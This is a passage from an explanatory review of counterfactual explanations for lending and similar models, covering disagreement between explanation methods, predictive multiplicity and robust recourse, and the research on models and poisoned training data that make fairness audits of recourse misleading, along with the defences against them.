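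More recently, Ignatiev and colleagues counted the features that different methods changed, using 3,755 predictions from tree-based models built with XGBoost, a widely used program. The predictions came from 21 data sets with 27 features on average. On the same predictions, DiCE changed an average of 2.3 features, a method called Growing Spheres changed 3.5, and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method changed 20.6. The last figure is high partly because that version minimises total distance rather than the number of changes, and because the researchers set it to reach a predicted probability of 1 rather than just cross the decision boundary.

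When they repeated the comparison on neural networks, DiCE's average hardly changed, but Growing Spheres' average rose to 9.8. The type of model can therefore matter more than Brughmans and colleagues found, at least for some algorithms.

Ignatiev and colleagues also counted the counterfactuals tied for the smallest distance, measured by the number of features changed. They treated values that the trees do not distinguish as one value. The median was 19 counterfactuals per prediction and the maximum was 17,697, excluding 428 predictions for which the count did not finish within five minutes. Some of the tied counterfactuals change the same feature and differ only in its new value. Even so, a provider using an agreed distance measure could often choose among several counterfactuals.

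### Whether the disagreement does any harm

Brughmans and colleagues accept that disagreement between algorithms does not make any of the explanations wrong, and they see advantages in variety. CBR found no counterfactual for the census woman, but nine other algorithms found one. When one algorithm proposes only a change of sex, another may propose a change the person can act on.

Whether having many explanations helps depends on whose interests the person choosing among them serves. Goethals and colleagues use a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, data scientists debugging their own company's model want to find its faults, and ten different explanations give them ten chances. The setting is adversarial when a bank faces a customer who suspects discrimination, because the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that does not mention sex.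 Barocas and colleagues worried about this power to choose the explanation, and the exclusion figures show that it has few technical limits.

One could try to take the choice away from the provider by automating it. Stefanowski describes a procedure that runs several algorithms, discards every counterfactual that another one beats on all the chosen criteria, and picks the remaining one closest to an ideal score. This makes good use of the disagreement between algorithms, but somebody must still select the algorithms and the criteria. Brughmans and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that merge several counterfactuals into one, since these methods may also disagree with one another.

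They would ideally let the affected person choose among the explanations. But a full set may overwhelm that person and reveal more of the model than a company wants competitors to know. For now they recommend that providers document how they arrived at an explanation and submit their reasons to a third party.

The third party would have a hard job, because a bank can choose an unhelpful explanation without being dishonest. In an earlier interview study that Brughmans and colleagues cite, 84% of practitioners said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work, and they tended to use the method they knew best. A bank that has always used DiCE would send the census woman the same explanation as a bank that switched to it last week to keep sex out of its letters.

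## Equally accurate models that give conflicting counterfactuals

Brughmans and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the explanation method. But a lender also chooses the model, and several models may predict defaults about equally well. Each has its own decision boundary, so a counterfactual that reverses one model's decision may not reverse another's.

### The Rashomon set

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2025), in *ElliCE*, define the Rashomon set as

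R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

F is the family of models under consideration, such as all linear formulas that use the same features. The loss L(f) measures how badly a model f fits the data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. A model in F belongs to the set if its loss exceeds that of f* by no more than the tolerance ε. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong predictions, and f* is wrong for 20% of past customers. With ε = 0.01, the set contains every model in F that is wrong for at most 21% of them.

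Researchers differ on the details of this definition. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) compares models with a satisfactory reference model instead of the best one. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), some definitions require models to fit the training data well, while others require them to predict well on unseen data.

### Two models that refuse the same applicant

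Suppose the invented lender has trained a second model, which also approves applications that score at least 30:

score = 0.4 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 3 × years in job − 4 × open debts

This example assumes that the two models are equally accurate. The second model gives the applicant 16 + 6 − 4 = 18 points, so both refuse. The table shows each model's result for the four counterfactuals from the first model.

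| Counterfactual | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £60,000 | 30, approves | 26, refuses |
| Seven years in the job | 30, approves | 33, approves |
| No debt and £52,000 | 30, approves | 26.8, refuses |
| No debt and five years in the job | 30, approves | 31, approves |

An applicant who gets a raise to £60,000 will be disappointed if the lender has switched to the second model in the meantime.

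The two models' nearest counterfactuals also conflict. With the MAD-weighted distance in population A, the nearest is an income of £60,000 for the first model and six years in the job for the second, both at a distance of 2.0. Six years in the job scores only 28 under the first model, so each model's nearest counterfactual fails under the other.

A lender that would rather have applicants blame their work history than their pay can use the second model. Its letters will correctly give that model's nearest counterfactual, and the lender will not have altered a model to mislead anyone. The choice is also easy to hide, because changing the random seed can be enough to produce another model. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compare this freedom to "researcher degrees of freedom", the many defensible choices by which a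 scientist can influence a result.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder it is to satisfy many models at once. One experiment used twelve small decision trees trained on the German credit data and looked at people whom at least half of the trees refused. Each person could change their features by a distance of at most 2, measured in standard deviations. On average, a single tree had a counterfactual within this limit for 99.5% of people. For 94.5%, every tree had one, though not necessarily the same one. Only 53.4% could satisfy all twelve trees with the same change. With a limit of 5, everyone could, so a common counterfactual existed for each person in this experiment but often required a larger change. Jabbari points out that other sets of models may have no common counterfactual.

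### What it costs to satisfy two models

Pawelczyk and colleagues were the first to study this problem. They considered a lender that replaces its model after giving advice, and one that is unsure which of several equally good models to use. Barocas and colleagues had already listed the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations, including that the model stays the same.

For each person refused by at least one of two models, f and g, the researchers find the smallest change that would make both models approve, then average the sizes of these changes. If the loan applicant's time in the job is counted in whole years, the smallest change is to an income of £48,000 and five years in the job. With these values, the applicant scores 30 under the first model and 30.2 under the second. The distance to these values is 2.3, compared with 2.0 for either model alone.

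They prove an upper bound on the average cost. The bound increases with the mistakes each model makes among the people it refuses and with how far those people's scores fall short. It also includes a term for the disagreement between the models:

average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the people whom at least one model refuses

Here f(x) and g(x) are the two models' scores relative to the threshold. The loan applicant is 10 points short under one model and 12 under the other, so they contribute 2 to this average. The bound does not depend directly on the models' overall accuracy, so equal accuracy across all customers does not guarantee that a counterfactual that works for both models will require only small changes.

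This is an upper bound, and the actual cost may be much lower. The proof also assumes that a person's distance from approval by both models is bounded by how far their scores fall short, which excludes pairs of models that never approve the same person.

The researchers tested three search methods on two sets of credit data. Two of the methods looked for the smallest change. The third, which the researchers had developed themselves, used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a compressed description of real cases, and searched within that description to keep the counterfactuals close to people who could exist. The researchers generated counterfactuals for one model and checked them on others with similar accuracy, including models of a different type.

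In nearly every test, counterfactuals close to the data remained valid more often when the model changed, though they did slightly worse on one data set when a linear model replaced a random forest. They also required larger changes, as measured by how far each feature moved in the population's ranking.

One refused applicant, who had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four over 90 days late, shows why. One of the smallest-change methods proposed a record with two payments 30 to 59 days late, two 60 to 89 days late and the same four over 90 days late. The method based on real cases proposed no late payments. Customers who deserve a loan mostly pay on time, so nearly any accurate model will approve somebody who does. Models have little data on combinations that hardly any real customer has, so they may disagree about them. The more robust advice is of limited use to this applicant,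 though, because late payments stay on a credit record for years.

### Selecting models that accept each other's counterfactuals

A lender with several models could take a majority vote and then explain the result. But even when most of the models refuse an applicant, the changes that would reverse the refusal may differ from model to model. In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested keeping only the counterfactuals that are valid for every model in the majority, and found that this left none in up to 70% of cases.

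Their own method chooses the decision and the counterfactuals together. It takes one counterfactual for the applicant from each model, then builds a network in which every model and every counterfactual is an "argument". A model and its own counterfactual support each other. Two models attack each other if they make different decisions about the applicant, and a model and another model's counterfactual attack each other if the counterfactual would not change that model's decision. If the user ranks the models, for example by accuracy, only the higher-ranked side of a conflict attacks. The method then returns the largest group of arguments that contains no conflict and can counter every attack from outside.

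The loan example needs a third invented model to show this at work:

score = 0.3 × income + 4 × years in job − 4 × open debts

The third model gives the applicant 16 points and also refuses. In population A, counting in whole years, its nearest counterfactual is six years in the job, the same as the second model's. Both of these models would still refuse the applicant at £60,000, the first model's counterfactual, and the first model would still refuse at six years in the job. The largest group without conflict is therefore the second and third models with their shared counterfactual, so the lender tells the applicant that six years in the job would be enough.

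If the lender uses the first model, this advice is wrong. The guarantee covers only the models in the selected group, so the lender has to make its decisions with that group, which can differ from one applicant to the next. The method also needs a valid counterfactual from each model, which gradient search does not always find.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two financial data sets and one about reoffending, with groups of 10, 20 and 30 small neural networks. The version with the strongest guarantees always returned at least one counterfactual, and all of them were valid for the selected models. The trade-off is that the method doesn't always follow the majority. In one of the paper's examples, three of five models make one decision and two make the other, but the counterfactual for each of the three is invalid for the other models in that majority, so the method adopts the minority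 decision.

This had little effect on accuracy in most of the tests. The largest loss was with 30 models on a credit dataset, where accuracy fell from 70.9% under majority voting to 68.2%. Ranking the models by accuracy removed that loss. It still seems odd to let the ease of explaining a decision influence the decision, and an applicant whom most models would approve could reasonably object.

### Covering a whole region of models

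A counterfactual accepted by every known model may still be rejected by the next one the lender trains, especially if it only just satisfies the known ones. Jabbari tested a method that finds the smallest change accepted by all 12 neural networks in a set. In at most 2% of cases, 50 unseen networks of the same design all accepted that change too.

ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, therefore looks for counterfactuals that are valid for a whole region of models. A linear model is a list of weights, so it can be treated as a point in space. The lender's first two models are the points (0.5, 2, −4) and (0.4, 3, −4). ElliCE starts from the weights of the best model, θ*, and approximates the Rashomon set around them by an ellipsoid:

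½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*) ≤ ε

The matrix H measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ* in each direction. If income and years in the job tend to rise together among past customers, a model can give less weight to one and more to the other and stay almost as accurate. The ellipsoid is then long in that direction. The lender's two models differ in how they divide weight between these two features.

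For any candidate counterfactual x′, a formula gives the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid would assign it:

lowest score = θ*ᵀx′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

The first term is the best model's score. The second is a safety margin, which grows with ε and is larger for candidates whose scores depend on weights that the data leave uncertain. ElliCE then finds the nearest x′ whose lowest score still reaches the threshold. It can search all possible values or only real cases from the training data.

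The guarantee applies to the ellipsoid, which is an approximation. For neural networks, the method varies only the weights in the last layer, so it covers only some of the networks that might be equally accurate. The guarantee also does not cover a lender that switches from a linear model to decision trees. Someone also has to choose ε, and Turbal and colleagues suggest a value that allows the loss to rise by about 10%.

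They tested the counterfactuals on models produced by retraining with new random seeds, adding random noise to the weights, or deliberately pushing the weights as far as the tolerance allowed. The table compares ElliCE with T:Rex, an earlier method for robust counterfactuals, on neural networks trained on a home-equity credit dataset. "Valid for all" is the share of counterfactuals that every test model accepted.

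| Test models | ElliCE: valid for all | ElliCE: distance | T:Rex: valid for all | T:Rex: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 3.53 | 83% | 3.12 |
| Random noise | 100% | 4.91 | 1% | 3.07 |
| Deliberately perturbed | 100% | 5.06 | 0% | 2.77 |

ElliCE's advantage is largest in the hardest tests, where its counterfactuals are also much further from the original input. The greater distance is expected, because Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the distance to the nearest robust counterfactual increases with ε. On the German credit data, by contrast, T:Rex was nearly as robust as ElliCE at a similar distance.

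Jabbari's comparison, which limited how far a counterfactual could be from the person's present data, was less favourable to ElliCE. On 24 linear models trained on the German data, with a distance limit of 5, only 25.5% of ElliCE's counterfactuals were valid for every model. Jabbari's method, which optimises directly for the listed models, reached 100%. On another set of credit data, both methods reached 100% on the listed models, but on 50 new ones ElliCE reached 99% and Jabbari's method 0%. ElliCE was helped by the fact that the new models came from the same kind of ellipsoid that it assumes. Even so, counterfactuals fitted to a list of models can fail badly on models outside it.

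### What robustness buys

Someone who will spend three years following a lender's advice benefits if the advice still works after the lender adopts a new model. But such advice requires a larger change, and the increase is greater for some people than for others.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a counterfactual becomes more robust only by moving to where favourable outcomes are more dominant in the data. Such places tend to reflect how the majority lives. The researchers also ran ElliCE and two other methods on 39 data sets. In most settings, as more counterfactuals survived a model update, the groups' burdens became more unequal, with each group's burden measured as its average cost of recourse multiplied by its refusal rate. Jabbari found a similar effect with 12 decision trees. People under 40 had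 a lower success rate than older people, by an average of 6.7 percentage points for a single tree and by 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy all the trees.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the provider should carry part of this burden. When it updates its model, it can train several equally good ones and use the one under which the most earlier counterfactuals remain valid. If a person's counterfactual has probability p of remaining valid under a randomly chosen model, the chance that it remains valid under at least one of k independent models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5%. However, the formula applies to one person, and the lender needs a single model for everybody. A lender that wanted to break its promise to someone could also use this search, since the chance that the person's counterfactual fails under at least one of the three models is also 87.5%.

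Requiring explanations to be robust rules out those that depend on an arbitrary choice of model, such as the £60,000 income in the loan example, but more than one can remain. The lender's first two models would both approve the applicant with either seven years in the job or an income of £70,000, so the lender can still choose whether to blame work history or income.

Turbal and colleagues say that ElliCE resolves this problem because it has a unique solution. That holds for linear models once someone has fixed the distance measure, the tolerance and the features that may change. Their example shows how much the choice of features matters. A 44-year-old man wanted to borrow 10,127 Deutschmarks over 48 months. ElliCE first proposed a smaller, shorter loan and an age of 54. After the researchers ruled out changes to age and several other features and asked for fewer changes, it proposed a registered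 telephone and a loan slightly smaller and shorter than in its first proposal.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) presents a method that returns several counterfactuals and lets the user choose among them. No counterfactual in the set can be improved for one model without becoming worse for another.

A robust counterfactual can also be a poor description of the model that made the decision. If the lender uses the first model, an applicant told that £70,000 would have been enough does not learn that £60,000 would also have been enough.

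The loss is more serious for somebody who suspects discrimination. Suppose the lender used the first model, which takes ten points off every woman's score, as in the earlier example, and the second model does not. The first model refuses the woman on £60,000 in that example only because of her sex. The second would give her and a man with the same record 26 points each and refuse both. Changing only her sex would therefore reverse the first model's decision but not the second's, so a search for robust counterfactuals would discard that counterfactual. To contest the decision, she needs explanations of the model the lender used, even if the choice of that model was arbitrary.

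## Models and training data altered so that counterfactuals mislead

A lender could train a model so that its counterfactuals mislead the people who check it, instead of choosing among ordinary models and accepting the counterfactuals they have. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) built neural networks that appear to treat two groups equally in a fairness test, although their owner can find much easier recourse for one of the groups.

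### A fairness test based on the cost of recourse

In the experiment, the model's owner wants to favour one group, such as men, over a protected group, such as women. An outside auditor uses counterfactual explanations to check whether the model does this.

Comparing refusal rates would not be enough. Suppose a lender refuses half of the men and half of the women, but the refused men are £2,000 of income short on average and the refused women are £20,000 short. The rates are equal, yet it is much harder for the women to get approved next time. The auditor therefore compares the average cost of recourse. Slack and colleagues call a model recourse fair if

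| average cost for refused members of the protected group − average cost for refused members of the other group | ≤ τ

The threshold τ is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. The paper reports the gaps in its experiments but does not set τ, so the auditor decides whether a small gap passes the test.

This definition uses the costs of the counterfactuals that a particular search method returns. If the method misses nearer counterfactuals, the test measures the method's mistakes as well as the model, and the owner can control which cases the method gets wrong.

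### How a small shift changes where the search ends

Many search methods, including Wachter and colleagues', move in small steps and can get stuck in a local minimum. Slack and colleagues say such methods "hill-climb". Where they get stuck can depend on where they start.

An example with one feature shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model scores loans only on their repayment period and approves those that score at least 30. The score falls steadily from 30 at 16 months to 20 at 37 months, then rises back to 30 at 40 months. A lender might like short loans because less can go wrong, and long ones because the instalments are small. An applicant asks for 36 months and is refused. For simplicity, the search moves one month at a time towards a higher score and ignores distance.

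| Start | Score at the start | One month shorter | One month longer | Search ends at | Distance from the applicant's 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 20.5 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16 months | 20 |
| 38 months | 23.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40 months | 4 |

A search that starts at 36 months moves toward shorter durations, where the score is higher, and continues down to 16. A search that starts at 38 months moves the other way and soon reaches 40. Both counterfactuals are valid for the applicant at 36 months, but the first requires a change of 20 months and the second a change of 4.

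An owner who knows about the dip at 37 months can add two months to the data of favoured applicants before running the search, which then finds the 40-month loan. For everyone else, including the auditor, the search starts from the real data and finds the 16-month loan. With one feature, the auditor could plot the score and see the nearer solution, but nobody can do that with 99 features.

### What the owner asks of the model

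Slack and colleagues train the network together with a shift, one small, fixed change to the features that the owner can add to the data of anyone in the favoured group. The training rewards accurate predictions. It also rewards recourse that requires changes of equal average size for the two groups when the search starts from people's real data, as the auditor's search will. Finally, it rewards recourse that requires only small changes for the favoured group when the search starts from the shifted data.

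The shift has to be small, and ideally the model would approve the shifted data outright, leaving the search little further to go. The researchers measure the required change from a person's real data, even when the search started from the shifted data, so a smaller change means that the favoured person really does have less to do. In the paper's illustration, men and women get similar recourse until the owner adds half a year to a man's age, after which the same method finds him an option that requires much less change.

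### Equal costs in the audit

The main experiment used the Communities and Crime data, which describe American communities by 99 numerical features. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime. Low risk is the favourable prediction, since a community rated as high-risk might lose funding. The protected group consists of communities where more than half the residents are black.

The researchers trained a separate network, with four layers of 200 neurons, against each of four search methods: Wachter and colleagues' method; a variant that also penalises squared changes; DiCE; and a method guided by prototypes, which pulls the counterfactual towards real cases with the desired outcome. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for each community, and the researchers kept the closest.

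| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift | Reduction | Favoured group under an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 19.11 |
| Wachter, sparse variant | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times | 27.33 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times | 19.21 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times | 11.90 |

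Under Wachter's method, an auditor would see average costs of 35.68 and 35.31 and conclude that recourse is equally hard for both groups. The shift, whose changes add up to only 0.8 standard deviations across all the features, lowers the favoured group's average cost to 1.76. The altered model classified 80.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so an auditor would not detect the alteration from its accuracy. Accuracy fell further with the sparse variant, to 77.9%.

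The manipulation was less successful under DiCE, where a gap of 6.99 remained between the groups. The protected group still needed changes about 16% larger than the favoured group did, and a strict auditor would object to that.

The reductions in the table also overstate what the favoured group gains, because they compare its recourse cost after the shift with its cost in the audit, which the altered training had raised. Under DiCE, the favoured group's cost was 11.90 with an ordinary model and 9.57 with the altered one after the shift, only a fifth lower. The ordinary model already had a gap of 24.41 between the groups under DiCE, so the alteration did more to hide that inequality than to help the favoured group. The favoured group did much better than with an ordinary model only under Wachter's method, where its cost fell to just over one eleventh, and under prototypes, where it fell by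 more than half.

The protected group often faced harder recourse under the altered model than under the ordinary one. With Wachter's method, its average recourse cost rose from 22.70 to 35.68. The owner equalised the costs in the audit by making recourse harder for both groups and then exempting one of them. An auditor who checks only the gap between the groups will miss this, and checking the level of the costs doesn't help because the auditor has no ordinary model for comparison.

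The attack was weaker on the German credit data, where the shift made the changes needed for recourse 1.8 to 2.2 times smaller. The search could change only seven features, and Slack and colleagues suggest that a model with more features is easier for its owner to manipulate. Some of the gaps printed for the German data do not match the group averages printed above them, so the Communities and Crime results are more reliable. On the much larger Adult data, with 33,000 people, the changes needed under DiCE became 2.1 times smaller. The researchers also let the search change categories on the German data, and the attack worked in three of four tests. It failed under the prototypes method when the shift also had to change categories.

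An auditor might check whether the counterfactuals are realistic. The researchers tested this by measuring how far each counterfactual was from the closest real case with the desired outcome, and comparing that with how far that case was from its own nearest neighbour. The counterfactuals found after the shift, which required only small changes, were the most realistic, so this check would not expose the owner either.

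### True explanations and a false conclusion

Every counterfactual in the experiment was valid, whether or not the search started from shifted data, so each was true of the individual it described. The auditor's mistake is to infer from them that the two groups are equally far from a favourable decision. That inference holds only if the search comes about equally close to the nearest counterfactual for both groups.

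Attacks on other kinds of explanation can make the explanation itself false. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) also describes an attack on LIME, which explains a decision by running the model on many artificial cases near the real one. A classifier can tell these artificial cases apart from real people. The researchers built a model that classified real criminal defendants by race alone and artificial ones by an irrelevant feature. LIME attributed the decisions to the irrelevant feature every time, which was false for every real defendant.

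In the counterfactual experiment, Slack and colleagues do not report how large the changes recommended to the protected group are after the same shift. If those changes stay large, the model really does put approval further out of reach for that group. If they shrink as much as the other group's, the model has near solutions for both groups, and the owner discriminates by telling only one group about them. This would still be unfair to the people who get the harder advice, but a test of the model could not detect it.

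### Three defences and what they cost

Slack and colleagues varied where the search starts. The table gives their results for Wachter's method on the Communities and Crime data. The accuracy and the size of the shift differ from row to row, which indicates that they trained a separate altered model for each kind of starting point.

| Start of the search | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift | Reduction | Accuracy |
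|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community's own data | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20 times | 80.9% |
| The average approved case | 42.4 | 42.3 | 2.50 | 17 times | 81.4% |
| A random point | 16.2 | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4 times | 80.2% |
| Own data plus random noise | 11.7 | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

Noise was the best defence here. It moves each feature by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, as much as the owner's original shift moved all 99 features combined. A shift of that size therefore hardly affects where the search begins.

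The drop in accuracy to 75.3%, which the paper counts as a drawback of this defence, is for a model trained to get around the noise. A lender that has not manipulated its model can add noise to its searches without changing any of its decisions, so this drawback seems to affect mainly lenders that have.

The defences also have drawbacks for the people who receive the explanations. Under prototypes, starting the search from noisy data led to average costs of 65 and 72, about three times those from starting with the community's own data. Some defences can also backfire. With the sparse variant, random starts strengthened the attack, raising the reduction from 2.3 to 7.4 times. Slack and colleagues call noise the most consistently effective option, but in their figures for the German credit data, it left a slightly larger reduction than either of the other starts under two of the three methods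 compared.

Slack and colleagues did not test Wachter and colleagues' precaution of keeping the best result from several random starts. That precaution should be harder to defeat, because the model's owner would have to keep every start from reaching the nearby solution.

Another defence is to let the search change fewer features. The researchers removed features from the search ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, and trained a new altered model at each step. With the smaller sets, they could no longer produce recourse that required only small changes, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. However, a counterfactual can never mention a feature that the search may not change. If the provider decides which features to remove, it can easily keep sex or race out of every explanation.

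The last defence is to use a smaller model, which is less able to fit its decision boundary around the auditor's search. Cutting the number of parameters to a quarter made the reduction considerably smaller, but also lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%. Honest lenders who used a smaller model would lose accuracy too. Slack and colleagues recommend the most compact model that is accurate enough.

Keeping the search method secret might also help, because the owner trained each model against a known method. Slack and colleagues defend the assumption that the owner knows the method by noting that regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for toxicity. They did not test whether a model trained to fool one method also fools another, and they tested only neural networks, although lenders often use decision trees and other simpler models. They left both questions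 to later research.

### What an exact search would fix

An exact method returns the nearest counterfactual and proves that none is nearer, so it does not stop at a local minimum. For the applicant who asked for 36 months, it would return 40 months from any starting point.

An exact search would have defeated the attack as Slack and colleagues designed it. The model's decision about a set of values does not depend on where a search started, so the close counterfactuals that the owner finds after the shift are just as valid for people's real data. An exact search from the real data would have found these or closer ones. Under Wachter's method, the favoured group's average distance in the audit could therefore have been at most 1.76, and the auditor could have compared it with the protected group's true distance.

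Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, prove a more general limit. If two people get the same decision, their distances to their nearest counterfactuals differ by at most the distance between the two people. This holds if the distance measure satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the repayment example, the nearest counterfactual is 4 months away for someone at 36 months and 2 months away for someone at 38, a difference equal to the 2 months between them. If the search is exact and the shifted data would still be refused, a small shift can therefore bring the nearest counterfactual only slightly closer.

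Similar applicants can still get completely different advice, even though the amount they have to change cannot differ so sharply. Suppose the model approved any period of up to 32 months or at least 40 months. Someone who asked for 35 months would be told that 32 would have been enough, and someone who asked for 37 would be told 40. Both are three months away from approval, but in opposite directions. Leofante and Potyka show that no method that returns only one counterfactual can avoid such jumps in every case, and they propose returning several. A model owner who cares about what applicants believe, rather than how much they have to change, could still exploit such a jump.

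Exact search is also slow. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, translate a neural network into linear constraints, with an on/off variable for each neuron, which an optimisation program then solves. In their main tests, on networks with two layers of ten neurons, the method found a counterfactual for every person, and these were closer than DiCE's. With larger networks, rounding problems in the optimisation program sometimes led to a worse counterfactual or none.

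Slack and colleagues' networks were far larger, with about 140,000 parameters. Such constraints can also only approximate these networks, because their neurons use a smooth function (tanh) instead of one made of straight pieces.

Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, point out that finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard even for piecewise-linear networks, so no known method is fast in every case. They tested search methods on 9,000 cases, using networks with 2 to 32 layers of 64 neurons. In 3,448 cases, an exact solver with a time limit found the nearest counterfactual and proved that it was the nearest. Their own method gives no such guarantee, but in 82.7% of those cases its counterfactual was at most 1% further away than the nearest one. This is encouraging for ordinary explanations but weaker evidence for an audit, because nobody had trained these networks to mislead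 the search.

Exact search is more practical for ensembles of decision trees. The trees only compare features with fixed thresholds, so any value between two neighbouring thresholds has the same effect, and the number of options is finite. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, built a search on this idea and compared it with other exact methods on ten data sets. They report that the changes found by inexact methods are regularly much larger than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as large. They also warn that these errors can burden some people more than others. Even if nobody cheats, an auditor who uses an inexact method could therefore see a gap between two groups that isn't in the model, or miss one that is.

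The attack is now a common argument for exact methods, as in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Other researchers look for counterfactuals that withstand small disturbances, and *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists one such method as a defence against Slack and colleagues' attack. Such methods may solve a different problem, however. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) treats small changes to a person's data separately from small errors in carrying out the advice. A counterfactual that tolerates such errors may still differ greatly from the one that a slightly different person receives.

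No search method helps if the owner controls what the auditor sees. An exact method needs the model's full internal structure, which an owner may refuse to share. *SoK* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a related case in which the owner also holds the data and gives the auditor only a sample. The owner can choose a sample that hides the influence of a protected attribute.

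### Poisoned training data

In the attack Slack and colleagues describe, the model's owner controls the whole training process. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can only add examples to the training data and wants to make recourse harder. This attacker needs to see the model's predictions and generate counterfactuals, but doesn't need to know how the model works inside. The lender may be the victim of such an attack, since many organisations train models on data they have not collected or checked themselves.

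The attack is easiest to follow with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the same decision as the most similar example in its training data. Suppose the training data contains two past customers, one refused with an income of £40,000 and one approved with an income of £60,000. The decision boundary is halfway between them, at £50,000, so the refused customer needs another £10,000 to be approved. Now somebody adds a fake customer who was refused with an income of £50,000. The boundary moves to £55,000, halfway between the fake customer and the approved one, and the refused customer now needs another £15,000.

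Artelt and colleagues prove that this always works for a case in the training data of such a classifier, provided that only one point on the decision boundary is nearest to the case. Adding an example at that point with the same unfavourable decision raises the case's cost of recourse. They also prove a version for a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by placing the boundary in the middle of the widest empty strip between them. Adding refused examples inside the strip pushes the boundary towards the approved cases and raises the cost of recourse for everyone who is refused.

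For other models, the researchers ran experiments. They generated counterfactuals with DiCE for refused people near the boundary, then added examples at or beyond these counterfactuals, labelled as refusals. After retraining the models, they measured how much larger the changes required by counterfactuals had become for refused people in the test data. The table gives the median increases on the Communities and Crime data, and its percentages are the shares of poisoned examples. FACE reaches its counterfactual along a path of feasible intermediate steps.

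| Model | Nearest real case, 10% | DiCE, 10% | Prototypes, 20% | FACE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 9.81 | 9.45 | 14.22 | 15.24 |
| Random forest | 4.32 | 6.85 | 13.65 | 11.17 |
| Neural network | 5.18 | 6.65 | 9.04 | 11.81 |

The increases were smaller on the German credit data and on a diabetes data set. Across all three data sets, the cost rose in 33 of the 36 combinations of data, model and search method, and the three exceptions all involved FACE. Unlike Slack and colleagues' attack, this one worked on random forests and linear models as well as neural networks.

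Targeting one group was harder. When the researchers poisoned only the examples of one sex or race, the difference in cost between the groups usually grew, but they often needed far more poison. For DiCE they used 40% instead of 10%, which widened the difference by 10.09 on the Communities and Crime data with a neural network, but by only 0.47 on the German credit data. Artelt and colleagues think the groups are too similar in their other features for the boundary to move for one and not the other.

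An exact search does not protect against poisoning. In Slack and colleagues' attack, a nearby counterfactual exists but the auditor's search misses it. Poisoning moves the decision boundary, so the nearest counterfactual really is further away. An applicant who is told to earn another £15,000 has received a correct description of the model, but cannot see that £10,000 would have been enough if nobody had tampered with the data.

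Removing the poisoned examples would solve the problem, but they are hard to find because they resemble real refused applicants. Artelt and colleagues tried two standard methods for detecting unusual cases. Many of the examples these methods flagged were poisoned, but the methods caught a smaller share of the poisoned examples than randomly flagging examples at the true rate of poisoning would have. The models became less accurate as the amount of poisoning grew, so a lender that tracks accuracy might notice a large attack on everyone. A small attack on one person or group reduces accuracy less and is easier to overlook.

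Search methods that aim for plausible counterfactuals may offer some protection, since attacks aimed at everyone needed two to four times as much poisoned data against prototypes and FACE as against DiCE. The researchers take this only as a hint and leave defences to later work. Their definition of poisoning suggests a check. Before using a new batch of data, a lender could train the model with and without it and compare the average cost of recourse, overall and for each group. A large increase would be a reason to inspect the batch, though not proof of tampering, because legitimate new data can also move the boundary.

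This check works only if the lender wants to find poisoned data. A lender that wanted to make recourse harder for one group could poison its own data and then train a model in the ordinary way. An auditor who inspected the training program would find nothing wrong with it, so the auditor would have to ask where each example came from.

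## Selective reporting of counterfactuals and what an auditor can detect

A lender can mislead applicants without a specially designed model or poisoned data. It can run an ordinary search several times and send the applicant whichever true counterfactual best suits the lender. An auditor who inspects the model and its training data will find nothing wrong with either.

### Where a provider can steer an explanation

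Goethals and colleagues sort a provider's opportunities to influence an explanation by stage. A provider can change the training data, the model, or the record of the person who asks for an explanation. It can also leave these alone and act only when it generates the explanation, a stage they call post-processing. They focus on post-processing because the people who write the explanations often have no authority over the model.

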